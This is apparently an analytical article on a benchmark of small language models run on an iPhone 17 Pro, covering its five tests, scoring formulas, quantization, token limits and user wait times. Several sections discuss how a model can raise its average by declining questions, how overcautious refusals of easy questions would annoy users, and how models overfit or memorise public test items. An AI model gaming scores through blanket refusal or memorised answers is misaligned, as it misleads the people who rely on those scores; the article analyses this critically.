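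In the remaining 240 tasks, none of the available tools fits, and the model should call nothing. In one example from EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, the user wants the area of a triangle and the only tool calculates body mass index. Both involve a height, so a model might call the tool by mistake. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports this kind of mistake from three models trained for tool use. For example, one of them called a tool that searches for lawsuits when a user asked about traffic laws in Texas. But the three models made unwanted calls in only 6, 11 and 17 of the 240 tasks, so this category may not distinguish much between models that are well trained in tool use.

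*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to grade a function call by its structure. A program splits the call into the function name and its values and compares them with the expected ones. For tasks with several turns, the grader checks the sequence of calls and the resulting state, such as which files are in which folder.

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) lists several ways a tool call can fail: the program can't parse it, a value is missing or has the wrong type, the model invented the tool, or a value is plausible but wrong. BFCL counts all of these as failures, but their consequences on a phone differ. An app can detect a malformed call and ask the model to try again, but a call that sets an alarm for 7 p.m. instead of 7 a.m. looks valid.

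Artificial Analysis doesn't repair faulty calls. A call that a runtime could not execute fails, "as it would in a real application". This is a sensible rule for a phone benchmark, though it makes the result depend partly on llama.cpp, which extracts the calls from the model's reply. A model whose format llama.cpp handles badly could do better in an app that uses a different parser.

The automatic grades are not always right either. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks, including BFCL v4, and disagreed with the official grade on 92 of them, or 18.5%. Some graders rejected valid solutions that took an unexpected route, and some compared the result with a wrong reference answer. The 18.5% covers all four benchmarks, two of which use a language model as the grader, so BFCL's own error rate could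 be much lower or higher. Still, a difference of a point or two on BFCL probably shouldn't decide anyone's choice of model.

An assistant with a high BFCL score is more likely to call the right function for a phone user's request and no others.

### Instruction following: IFBench

IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) took real requests from a collection of chatbot conversations and added constraints that a short program can check, such as "Maintain a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences." They wrote 58 new constraints because many models had learned to handle the 25 in an older test, IFEval, without getting much better at unfamiliar ones.

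Artificial Analysis uses 294 of these prompts, and an answer counts as correct only if it satisfies every constraint in the prompt. The checking program runs in "loose" mode, which ignores extras such as an introductory line or bold type.

The program doesn't check whether the answer is good. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not use any word twice. A model can obey that constraint and still write a useless recipe. They also found signs of such a trade-off when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for meeting constraints. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which rates answers to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

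A high IFBench score suggests that a model will keep a message under 50 words or put a shopping list in the requested format, but it's weaker evidence that the message will be good.

### Factual knowledge: AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is Artificial Analysis' own test, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. According to the paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and a filter kept those difficult enough that only an expert would know the answer. Artificial Analysis gives the model no search tool and tells it in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

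One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A language model grades the reply in one of four ways:

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "24.8" | correct |
| "25" | partially correct |
| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | incorrect |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | not attempted |

The phone benchmark turns these grades into two scores:

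accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

non-hallucination = 1 − incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The second formula takes only the questions the model did not answer correctly and measures how often it avoided a wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 600 of the 6,000 questions right, gets 2,700 wrong and declines the other 2,700. Its accuracy is 10% and its non-hallucination score is 50%. A partially correct answer counts the same as a refusal in both formulas.

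A model with a high accuracy score would help phone users when they need a fact and have no connection. A model with a high non-hallucination score could help them more often, because when it declines a question, the app can pass that question to a web search or a larger model. If the model gives a confident wrong answer instead, the app has no reason to pass the question on.

### Science and mathematics: GPQA Diamond and MATH-500

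GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A question might give the lifetimes of two quantum states and ask which energy difference would let a physicist tell them apart. A program extracts the chosen letter from the model's reply and compares it with the answer key. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

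MATH-500 has 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. A typical problem might ask for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3), which are (3, π/2). The model has to work step by step and put its final answer in a box. The grader first checks the answer symbolically, so that 1/2 and 0.5 match, and uses a language model only when that check is inconclusive.

Few people will ask their phone graduate-level chemistry questions. MATH-500 is closer to ordinary use, since students might want help with homework. Otherwise, the two tests mainly indicate whether a model can reason correctly through several steps. MATH-500 also hardly separates the two tied models, since both score above 90%.

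### How the average works

The five tests count equally, and AA-Omniscience's share is split between its two scores:

average = (BFCL + IFBench + GPQA Diamond + MATH-500 + (accuracy + non-hallucination) ÷ 2) ÷ 5

Accuracy and non-hallucination therefore each count for a tenth of the total. The table also shows what a model would score if it declined every question and every tool call (author's arithmetic).

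| Score | Questions | Runs | Share of the average | Score for declining everything | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 640 | 5 | 20% | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| IFBench | 294 | 5 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 6,000 | 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | same 6,000 | 1 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 5 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 5 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

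A model that does nothing would score 16.7 out of 100, because it would correctly handle all 240 BFCL tasks that have no suitable tool and would never give a wrong fact. If it also picked a random letter on GPQA Diamond, it would reach almost 22. LFM2.5-230M, the smallest model that Artificial Analysis highlights, scores 27. Low scores therefore reflect much less ability than they seem to, and a score of 27 doesn't mean that a model can do about a quarter of what a phone user might ask.

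### How refusals created the tie

Nanbeige4.2-3B and LFM2.5-2.6B both average 63, but they behave very differently when they don't know a fact. LFM2.5-2.6B has a non-hallucination score of 79%, and Nanbeige4.2-3B has 33%. This score counts for a tenth of the average, so the 46-point difference is worth 4.6 points (author's arithmetic). If LFM2.5-2.6B had also scored 33%, it would have averaged about 58.

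Artificial Analysis itself notes that LFM2.5-2.6B would place below Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning), Ornith-1.0-9B and Nanbeige4.2-3B on the other four tests alone. The two Qwen3.5 9B variants have non-hallucination scores of 24% and 1%. If the reasoning variant had matched LFM2.5-2.6B's 79%, its average would have risen from 61 to at least 66, and it would have ranked first.

Artificial Analysis chose how much weight to give non-hallucination. Its main index currently gives accuracy 10% and non-hallucination 5%, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If the phone benchmark split its 20% for AA-Omniscience in the same proportion, LFM2.5-2.6B's advantage from refusals would shrink to about 3.1 points, and Nanbeige4.2-3B would probably lead by one or two points.

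### Should a model earn points for refusing?

Artificial Analysis says it includes non-hallucination because it wants small models to show that they can be trusted, by not answering or acting when they don't know what is right. It doesn't expect them to know much about obscure subjects.

Jackson and colleagues' results support the first half of this. Among the models they tested, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. A small model can't store as many facts as a large one, but it can apparently learn to recognize when it lacks a fact. Rewarding this skill gives developers of small models something they can realistically improve.

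The size of the reward for declining to answer is harder to defend. No model on the iPhone has an accuracy above 15%, so differences in accuracy can move the average by at most 1.5 points. Non-hallucination scores range from 1% to at least 79%, a difference that moves the average by at least 7.8 points. For models this small, AA-Omniscience therefore mostly measures how readily they decline. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would score 50 on this test, while LFM2.5-2.6B scored at most about 47.

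Jackson and colleagues noticed a similar problem with their original formula, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A model that refused every question would have come fourth out of 36. They add that no real model came close to doing this, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest a smaller penalty for wrong answers as a possible fix.

At the margin, the phone benchmark's formula is more reasonable. Suppose a model is unsure about one question and wants the highest expected score. From the two formulas, it should answer only if its chance of being right is greater than

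1 ÷ (1 − accuracy + non-hallucination)

Assuming an accuracy of 10%, the threshold for a model with LFM2.5-2.6B's non-hallucination score of 79% is about 59%. Many users would probably accept that, as it only requires an answer to be somewhat more likely right than wrong. At the same accuracy, a model with Nanbeige4.2-3B's non-hallucination score of 33% has a threshold of 81%. The formula is therefore stricter with models that already guess a lot, for no obvious reason.

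It's also unclear whether models would refuse as often when people use them on a phone. The test prompt includes an explicit invitation to admit ignorance, which most people don't write when they ask a question. LFM2.5-2.6B might guess more often without it. Users would also be more annoyed if a cautious model refused a question it could answer, such as how long to boil an egg, than if it didn't give a value for coal coke. The test hardly shows whether models refuse such easy questions, because the filter removed them.

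BFCL handles this better, because it also has 400 tasks that a model fails if it doesn't call a function. A fairer test of factual caution would likewise mix questions that a small model should be able to answer with ones that it shouldn't be expected to know. Until the benchmark includes such a test, it makes sense to read the non-hallucination score separately from the average. The score matters a lot for an app that can look up whatever the model declines to answer, and less for one that only rewrites the user's own text.

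### Tests written for phone tasks

The five tests cover abilities that AI models on phones need, but their questions don't come from phone use. Researchers published at least two tests in 2025 that tried to base their questions on phone use.

*Mobile-MMLU* (Bsharat, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) contains 16,186 multiple-choice questions in 80 everyday fields, such as first aid, cooking and travel planning. The questions include how to remove oil stains from a driveway and whether it's safe to make a long drive the day after the check-engine light comes on. Bsharat and colleagues (2026) explain in the journal version that reviewers accepted a question only if people were likely to have it while using a phone, for example when commuting or cooking, and would naturally use the phone to look for help.

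Bsharat and colleagues' results show that a general test can mislead someone choosing a model for a phone. Falcon3-10B scored 71.6% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and Qwen2.5-3B only 65.4%. On the everyday questions, the much smaller Qwen model scored higher, at 68.1% to Falcon's 54.3%. But across the eleven models they class as mobile-friendly, the two rankings mostly agree, with a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. Someone relying on a general test would have found roughly the right group of models, though not always the best one.

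Mobile-MMLU has its own problems. OpenAI's models wrote the questions, and one of those models, GPT-4o, also judged them more relevant to phones than MMLU's. In one published question about baking powder, two of the four options are identical. The order of the options also strongly affected small models' scores. Phi-3.5-mini got 46% when the correct answer was always A and 88% when it was always D. GPQA Diamond also has four options per question, so their order could affect its scores too, though less if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters.

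Lu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *SmartBench*, started from the features that Apple, Huawei, Xiaomi and three other phone makers had already released. They divided these into 20 tasks, including summarizing calls and messages, polishing text, suggesting replies and sorting notifications, and wrote or collected 2,973 examples in Chinese. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 10. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.83 with those of human experts, which is good for tasks without a single correct answer. (Several of the researchers work for the phone maker vivo, whose own model came first.)

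Lu and colleagues argue that models on phones rarely have to do mathematics or write code. If so, the August benchmark gives too much weight to MATH-500, and probably to GPQA Diamond too. Together they make up 40% of the average. The benchmark has no separate test for summaries, rewriting or notifications, which are what phone makers offer. IFBench includes some writing requests but checks only whether the answers meet the constraints.

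Bsharat and colleagues mention several other tests that are closer to what a phone assistant does than BFCL's file-folder tasks are. HammerBench tests tool use on phones when the user gives imperfect instructions or changes the subject. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 real Android apps. Artificial Analysis plans to look into tests made for small models and on-device use.

For now, the average is probably good enough to narrow the 41 builds to a handful. Someone who mainly wants message summaries should then try that handful on a few dozen of their own messages, because none of the benchmark's published scores measure that task.

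### Public test questions

Four of the five tests, which make up 80% of the average, use questions that anyone can download. A developer can include these questions in the training data, by accident or on purpose, and the model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. This problem, called contamination, is a particular concern for MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, where the model only has to produce a short final answer. Running each question five times doesn't help, since the model can reproduce the same memorized answer every time.

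Artificial Analysis doesn't describe any check for contamination in its phone methodology, so it's hard to tell how much, if at all, contamination raised any model's score. Someone could test for it by writing new problems of the same difficulty and seeing which models do much worse on them.

IFEval, the older instruction test, shows how much scores on a public test can overstate a model's ability. Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 82.4 on IFEval but 28.9 on IFBench, which has the same kind of task with new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to the old constraints. They also chose the new constraints to be difficult, which must explain part of the drop. IFBench and a set of training constraints are now public too, so IFBench scores could also come to overstate ability.

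AA-Omniscience has better protection. Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of the 6,000 questions and kept the rest private for this reason. Its weakness is that some questions contain errors. Artificial Analysis now uses a revised version with 3,000 questions for its main index. It corrected or clarified some of the old questions and removed the published 600. The August phone scores come from the original set.

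The main index still included GPQA Diamond in November 2025 but has since dropped it, and its current methodology doesn't list MATH-500. The strongest models may have become too good at both tests. Small models aren't quite that good yet, at least on GPQA Diamond, where Nanbeige4.2-3B scores 67% and the best model 79%.

### Quality lost to quantization

Artificial Analysis scores the compressed builds, so the average already includes any loss from quantization. The loss matters to anyone who compares these scores with a developer's own, which usually come from the full-precision model, or who plans to use a different build of the same model.

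In the earlier test, steven0226 found almost no loss at Q4_K_M for a 9-billion-parameter model. Lu and colleagues found considerably larger losses when they ran 4-bit versions of two smaller models, BlueLM-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, on a vivo phone. They used 50 questions for each of SmartBench's 20 tasks and compared the grades with those of the 16-bit originals.

| Task | BlueLM-3B, 16-bit → 4-bit | Qwen2.5-3B, 16-bit → 4-bit |
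|---|---|---|
| Summarizing documents | 7.22 → 4.98 | 6.89 → 4.44 |
| Summarizing meetings | 6.85 → 5.25 | 6.67 → 4.84 |
| Summarizing calls | 7.00 → 6.77 | 6.86 → 6.29 |
| Correcting text | 2.83 → 2.24 | 1.67 → 1.17 |
| Summarizing messages | 7.92 → 7.80 | 8.00 → 7.88 |
| Extracting names and places | 7.15 → 7.05 | 6.13 → 6.08 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 6.96 → 6.35 | 6.71 → 6.08 |

On average, the models kept about 91% of their original grade. They extracted names and places almost as well as before, but their grade for summarizing documents fell by about a third.

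Several things could explain why this looks so much worse than steven0226's result. The models are a third of the size, and smaller models may have less spare capacity. The tasks require free text, where one bad token can spoil the text after it, while the earlier test used multiple-choice questions. Lu and colleagues also used a different 4-bit method, from the chip maker Qualcomm, and ran the models on the phone's AI processor instead of through llama.cpp. Their experiment can't separate these causes, so the 9% loss may not apply to Q4_K_M.

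If it did, a model that would score 69 at full precision would score 63 in the benchmark. That six-point drop is much larger than the two-point gap between first and fourth place, so a model that copes unusually well with compression could rank above one that is better at full precision. The benchmark's ranking is still the right one for someone who will use the same Q4_K_M build, but it could change with another 4-bit method or a larger build. To show by how much, Artificial Analysis would have to score the full-precision versions on the same five tests.

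## Limiting the length of an answer

The scores in the previous section come from tests with a 16K context limit. Artificial Analysis also gives scores under a much looser limit and a much tighter one:

- At 64K, the prompt and everything the model writes have to fit in about 65,000 tokens.
- At 16K, they have to fit in about 16,000. This is the limit for the main ranking.
- Under the one-minute budget, an answer may be only as long as what the iPhone 17 Pro can write in 60 seconds. A fast model therefore gets more tokens than a slow one.

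Under every limit, an attempt counts as wrong if it runs out of tokens before the final answer. The limits are much higher in Artificial Analysis's main index, where reasoning models may write as much as their developers allow.

The table shows the leading models under each limit. A dash means that the launch article gives no score.

| Model | 64K | 16K | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | 66 | 59 | – |
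| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 65 | 63 | 18 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 64 | 63 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) | 64 | 61 | 14 |
| Ornith-1.0-9B | – | 62 | – |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | – | 58 | 47 |
| LFM2-2.6B-Exp | – | – | 45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (Non-reasoning) | – | – | 44 |

At 64K, as at 16K, the top four models' scores are too close for their order to mean much. Ling 3.0 Tiny gains seven points when the limit rises from 16K to 64K, moving from behind at least four other models to first place. For the four models with both scores, the one-minute budget lowers the score by between 11 and 47 points.

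### Does one minute reverse the ranking?

The one-minute budget reverses only part of the 16K ranking, although Artificial Analysis writes that it "inverts the order completely". Among the four models with a score under both limits, LFM2.5-8B-A1B goes from last to first, but LFM2.5-2.6B and Nanbeige4.2-3B beat Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) under both. Of the five pairs that weren't tied at 16K, three change places.

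A complete reversal would also put the weakest models on top, which can't really happen because a model that does badly with 16K tokens won't do much better with fewer. LFM2.5-230M, for example, scores 27 at 16K. It finishes the standard request in 0.9 seconds, so it can write about 17,000 tokens in a minute. The one-minute limit hardly restricts it, and its score should stay near 27. That would put it ahead of Nanbeige4.2-3B, one of the two top models at 16K, but 20 points behind LFM2.5-8B-A1B.

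The share of its 16K score that each model keeps is more informative than the ranking. LFM2.5-8B-A1B keeps 81% and LFM2.5-2.6B keeps 60%, while Nanbeige4.2-3B keeps only 29% and Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) only 23%. The last two therefore need more than a minute on this phone for most of what they can do on these tests.

### Token use

Models vary widely in how many tokens they use. Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) used 74.5 million in one pass through the tests, while Gemma 4 E4B (Reasoning) used 5.2 million and scored within two points of it. If one pass means answering each of the 7,632 questions once, they averaged about 9,800 and 680 tokens per question, respectively. The iPhone's memory bandwidth limits a 9-billion-parameter model to roughly 14 tokens a second, so the average Qwen answer would take almost 12 minutes at best.

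Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) also reached the 16K limit on 29% of its generations, but raising the limit to 64K increases its score by only three points, from 61 to 64. Some of the cut-off answers may have been too long even for 64K. Others probably came from AA-Omniscience, where further reasoning rarely helps a model that never learned the fact. A model can also get stuck repeating itself. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), a study of reasoning models on programming tasks, found that such loops were common when the reasoning ran over the limit. The 16K limit lowers Ling 3.0 Tiny's score more, because its answers evidently improve with more room.

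### How long the limits are in minutes

The one-minute budget is a simple product:

token budget = output speed × 60

Nanbeige4.2-3B generates 14 tokens a second, which gives it about 850 tokens (the unrounded speed must be slightly above 14). The launch article omits the speeds of most other models, but their end-to-end times set a lower bound on speed, and the phone's memory bandwidth sets an upper bound. The table uses these bounds for the other three models.

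| Model | Tokens per second | Tokens in one minute | Time to write 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 45 to 80 | 2,700 to 4,800 | 3 to 6 minutes |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 32 to 48 | 1,900 to 2,900 | 6 to 9 minutes |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 14 | 850 | 19 minutes |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10 to 14 | 600 to 850 | 20 to 28 minutes |

A full 16K-token answer from Nanbeige4.2-3B would thus take nearly 20 minutes, and a full 64K-token answer about an hour and a quarter, both longer than most people would wait for an answer on a phone.

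Artificial Analysis says that generating 64K tokens at 55 tokens a second could take more than twenty minutes. At a constant speed it would take slightly less (65,536 ÷ 55 is 1,192 seconds, or 19.9 minutes), but the speed falls as the context grows, and an average drop of 1% is enough to push the time past twenty minutes. The article doesn't name the model, but 55 tokens a second would fit Ling 3.0 Tiny, which finishes the standard request in 5.7 seconds and at that speed would spend 4.7 of them generating the answer.

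Long answers therefore take longer than the table shows, especially on a phone without a cooler. If heat slowed Nanbeige4.2-3B to 8 tokens a second, the earlier estimate for a hot phone, the 16K-token answer would take more than half an hour.

The one-minute budget also leaves out the time to read the prompt. Liquid AI's *Compare Pipette Results* notes that dividing tokens by speed gives the time for only one phase of a request, so it doesn't predict the whole wait. The omission hardly matters for a short question, but if an app puts 4K tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before the question, Nanbeige4.2-3B would need about 12 seconds to read them at the 330 tokens a second estimated earlier. The user would wait 72 seconds, or the model would have to be limited to about 680 tokens instead of 850.

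### How AA-Omniscience grades an unfinished answer

In most of the tests, an unfinished answer earns no points. AA-Omniscience is more complicated because it scores wrong and missing answers differently.

Taken literally, Artificial Analysis's rule for unfinished answers would count them as hallucinations, even though the model never stated anything false. But the instructions that Jackson and colleagues gave the grading model list an empty response as an example of "not attempted", and a model that runs out of tokens while still reasoning normally gives an empty answer. Under these instructions, running out of tokens would improve the non-hallucination score.

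Suppose a model gets 600 of the 6,000 questions right and 2,700 wrong, declines 960, and runs out of tokens on the other 1,740, which is 29%. If the unfinished answers count as incorrect, its non-hallucination score is

1 − (2,700 + 1,740) ÷ 5,400 = 18%

and if they count as not attempted, it is

1 − 2,700 ÷ 5,400 = 50%

Non-hallucination is a tenth of the average, so the choice is worth 3.2 points, more than the gap between first and fourth place at 16K. (The 29% is the rate for Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) across all the tests. Its rate on AA-Omniscience alone could be quite different.)

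BFCL has a similar problem in its 240 tasks where the right response is to call no tool. A model that runs out of tokens before calling a tool technically meets that requirement.

The grading of unfinished answers matters most for the lowest scores. If they count as refusals in both tests, a model that never finishes an answer scores 16.7, the same score the previous section calculated for a model that declines every question. The one-minute scores of Nanbeige4.2-3B (18) and Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) (14) would then be close to the score of a model that finishes nothing. If unfinished answers count as wrong everywhere, that model scores 0, and the 18 and 14 must come from answers that the models finished in time.

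Unfinished answers probably count as wrong, since Artificial Analysis states its rule for all five tests. In that case, long reasoning can lower the non-hallucination score, though the name suggests that only false claims do. Artificial Analysis could settle this by publishing Nanbeige4.2-3B's non-hallucination score at one minute. Most of the model's reasoning would be unfinished by then, so the score should fall below the 33% it gets at 16K if unfinished answers count as wrong, and rise above 33% if they count as refusals.

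Liquid AI runs its own quality tests with another limit, 32,768 tokens for the prompt and output together. According to Liquid AI's *Evaluation Methodology*, the scorer removes unfinished reasoning and grades whatever is left, which is usually nothing. But if a model's chat format puts the opening marker of the reasoning in the prompt, the scorer can't recognize the reasoning and grades all of it, so an unfinished answer could pass if it already contains the right result. Liquid AI also keeps a strict count in which every answer that stops during its reasoning fails, but doesn't use it for the published scores.

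### When reasoning stops paying off

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, studied what happens when reasoning and answer have to share a fixed number of tokens. They ran models from Alibaba's Qwen family with thinking on and off, under the same limits, and split the accuracy with thinking into two parts:

accuracy = (share finished × accuracy when finished) + (share cut off × accuracy when cut off)

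On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4% of its answers within 512 tokens and got 99.0% of those right. It also got credit for 31.8% of the unfinished answers, because the grading program looked for a usable number in the incomplete text, which brought its overall score to 56.9%. Under Artificial Analysis' rule, the unfinished answers would score zero and the overall score would be 37%. With thinking off, the same model scored 93.1% and averaged 152 tokens per answer.

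The larger Qwen3.5-9B is also in the phone benchmark. With thinking on, it scored 15.5% with a limit of 512 tokens and 41.8% with a limit of 1,024. With thinking off, it scored 93.2% and 94.6%. The iPhone can generate roughly 600 to 850 tokens a minute with this model, which is between the two limits. For simple math within a minute on this phone, the model is clearly better with thinking off.

Harder problems need more reasoning. On MATH-500, Nie and colleagues compared the two modes of Qwen3-8B:

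| Token limit | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% |

Thinking began to help somewhere between the two limits, and its advantage was still small at 4,096 tokens. Nanbeige4.2-3B would need between two and a half and five minutes to write that many tokens on the iPhone. The point at which thinking begins to help depends on the model and the task, so it could be different for Nanbeige4.2-3B, but the model's fall from 63 to 18 fits the pattern.

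Turning reasoning off doesn't guarantee short answers. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B scored 59.8% on MATH-500 with 1,024 tokens, about nine points lower than with 2,048. Nie and colleagues ran the two tests on different hardware, which can shift results by about five points. Long answers may be why Qwen3.5 9B (Non-reasoning), the best model in the phone benchmark at tool use and science with 16K tokens, isn't among the top three at one minute.

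Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares this with cutting the model off. Lowering a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's limit from 8K tokens to 2,048 reduced its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its answers hit the limit. Two versions trained for shorter reasoning used about the same number of tokens and scored 61.0% and 62.3%. The low one-minute scores therefore don't prove that small models need long reasoning to do well, since some of them may have learned to write far more than they need.

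### Ending the reasoning early

The one-minute budget is also stricter than a well-designed app would be. Artificial Analysis doesn't mention telling the models about the limit, and it gives them no chance to answer once the minute is up. An app could try to do both.

A warning alone might not help much, since *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* reports that models don't reliably keep to a token limit given in the prompt. Forcing them to stop reasoning works better. If a model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model goes on to its answer. With this method, the accuracy of most models rose steeply over the first few thousand reasoning tokens and then leveled off. Qwen3-8B and two other models of about its size did better with a suitable limit than without one. No single limit suited every model, and on some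 tasks any extra reasoning made the answers worse.

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) describes similar results for a model that accepts images as well as text. NVIDIA limited the model's reasoning to between 2K and 12K tokens, plus another 500 to finish, and found that the right limit improved accuracy on several tasks. NVIDIA suspects that the limit stopped loops and overlong reasoning about simple problems.

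Nie and colleagues gave the answer a separate token budget. They took 106 MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed to finish with thinking off, and let it reason about each for 1,024 tokens, which was never enough to finish. Taking the answers from the cut-off text got 10.4% right, compared with 35.8% when the model read its unfinished reasoning and then wrote a short answer with thinking off. On the iPhone, this second step would be similar to the standard request, with about 1,000 tokens to read and up to 256 to write, so it would take Nanbeige4.2-3B around 21 seconds.

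Another option is to have a second model read the unfinished reasoning and choose the answer. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) tested a model called Jev in this role on five multiple-choice tests. After 1,500 tokens of reasoning, Jev's choices were 4.1 percentage points more accurate than the answers the reasoning models gave when forced to answer at that point. But Jev's accuracy seems to come partly from its own knowledge. It got 68.0% right from the questions alone, while the reasoning models got 65.5% after 500 tokens. A second model would also take up memory that a phone may not have, and Jev only works when there are options to choose from.

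Nanbeige4.2-3B's 18 is therefore the score for an app that discards every unfinished answer. An app that ended the reasoning after 40 seconds would have 20 seconds, or about 280 tokens, left for the answer, which is enough for most questions on a phone. It would probably score higher, though the gain would have to be measured.

### How long people wait

Older research on computer interfaces settled on the rules of thumb that a response within about 1 second keeps the user's train of thought going and that attention drifts after about 10 seconds. Language models have made people somewhat more patient, or at least more willing to see a delay as useful.

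*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people did writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before its first word. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the thoughtfulness of the answers at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.1 in the other two groups. They also rated the answers as slightly less useful than those who waited 9 seconds did. The wait had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay and commented on it, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 7% called it frustrating or otherwise unpleasant.

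This is weak support for allowing long waits on a phone. Tan and colleagues paid the participants to finish the tasks on a computer, so they couldn't give up and do something else. The longest wait was also only 20 seconds, a third of the one-minute budget.

People who are free to leave do react to delays. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 324,029 conversations from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two chatbots. Busy servers delayed some answers more than others of the same length from the same model, which let the researchers separate the effect of waiting from the effect of the answer. Each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of roughly 22%. Most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of waits. People were also less likely to continue after a slow reply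 in the paper's data on 4.4 million ChatGPT replies.

At that rate, going from LFM2.5-2.6B's 8.0 seconds on the standard request to Nanbeige4.2-3B's 21.4 seconds would mean losing about 2 percentage points, and going from 8 seconds to a minute would mean losing about 4. These are rough estimates extrapolated to a different kind of use, and they could well be too low for the longest waits.

The one-minute budget does not distinguish between time the user spends reading and time spent waiting. At 14 tokens a second, Nanbeige4.2-3B writes about 600 words a minute, more than twice as fast as most people read. If it answers directly, the user can start reading almost at once and will barely notice that the full answer takes a minute, but if it reasons first, the user may wait the whole minute for the first useful word.

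Showing some of the reasoning may help. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants generally took a chatbot's visible thinking time as a sign of effort, and they described more trust in its suggestions when the display stressed expertise. *Waiting for GPT* (2026), a pilot study of slow AI systems that look up documents before answering, found that users cared more about informative feedback than about how fast the system felt. A good progress display might therefore make a one-minute wait acceptable, but probably not a twenty-minute one.

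### Which limit is realistic?

The 16K limit is too loose for most phone use. Artificial Analysis calls it lenient, since phones often allow less than 4K. Its results page still uses 16K as the main limit and shows the 64K scores beside it. The 16K ranking mostly measures how good a model is for someone willing to wait almost indefinitely for an answer.

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that one minute may be closer to the longest wait that phone users will tolerate. In a conversation, a minute is probably too long if the user sees nothing until the end. It could be too short for a longer job, such as summarizing a document while the user makes coffee, though the app would have to stay on the screen.

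Nanbeige4.2-3B's score of 18 in the one-minute ranking probably greatly understates how many everyday requests it would finish in that time. A competition math problem can take hundreds of tokens of working, while a request to set an alarm needs very few. The size of the difference is unclear because reasoning models sometimes write a lot even for easy questions. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, failed to finish many grade-school problems within 1,024 tokens.

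A ranking at 4K would be a useful addition. That limit would match the context limits that Artificial Analysis considers typical, and it would be the same for every model, so the ranking wouldn't depend on one phone's speed. Artificial Analysis could produce it without running the models again, by marking as wrong any answer from the 16K tests that went over 4K.

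## Choosing a model from the iPhone 17 Pro results

For someone who cares only about the average score and the speed, most of the 33 builds that ran on the iPhone 17 Pro are out at once, because some other build scores higher and also finishes sooner. Artificial Analysis lists six models that no other model beats on both measures. They make up the Pareto frontier:

| Model | Average score (16K) | End-to-end time | Parameters | Weights at Q4_K_M |
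|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | 27 | 0.9 s | 0.23 billion | 0.1 GB |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 45 | 2.9 s | about 1 billion | 0.6 GB |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 5.7 s | 8.5 billion (1.5 active) | 5.2 GB |
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | 59 | 5.7 s | 7.9 billion (1.3 active) | 4.8 GB |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 8.0 s | 2.7 billion | 1.6 GB |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 21.4 s | about 4 billion | 2.4 GB |

(The weights are estimates from the usual 4.89 bits per parameter, except for Nanbeige4.2-3B, where 2.4 GB is the size of the file.)

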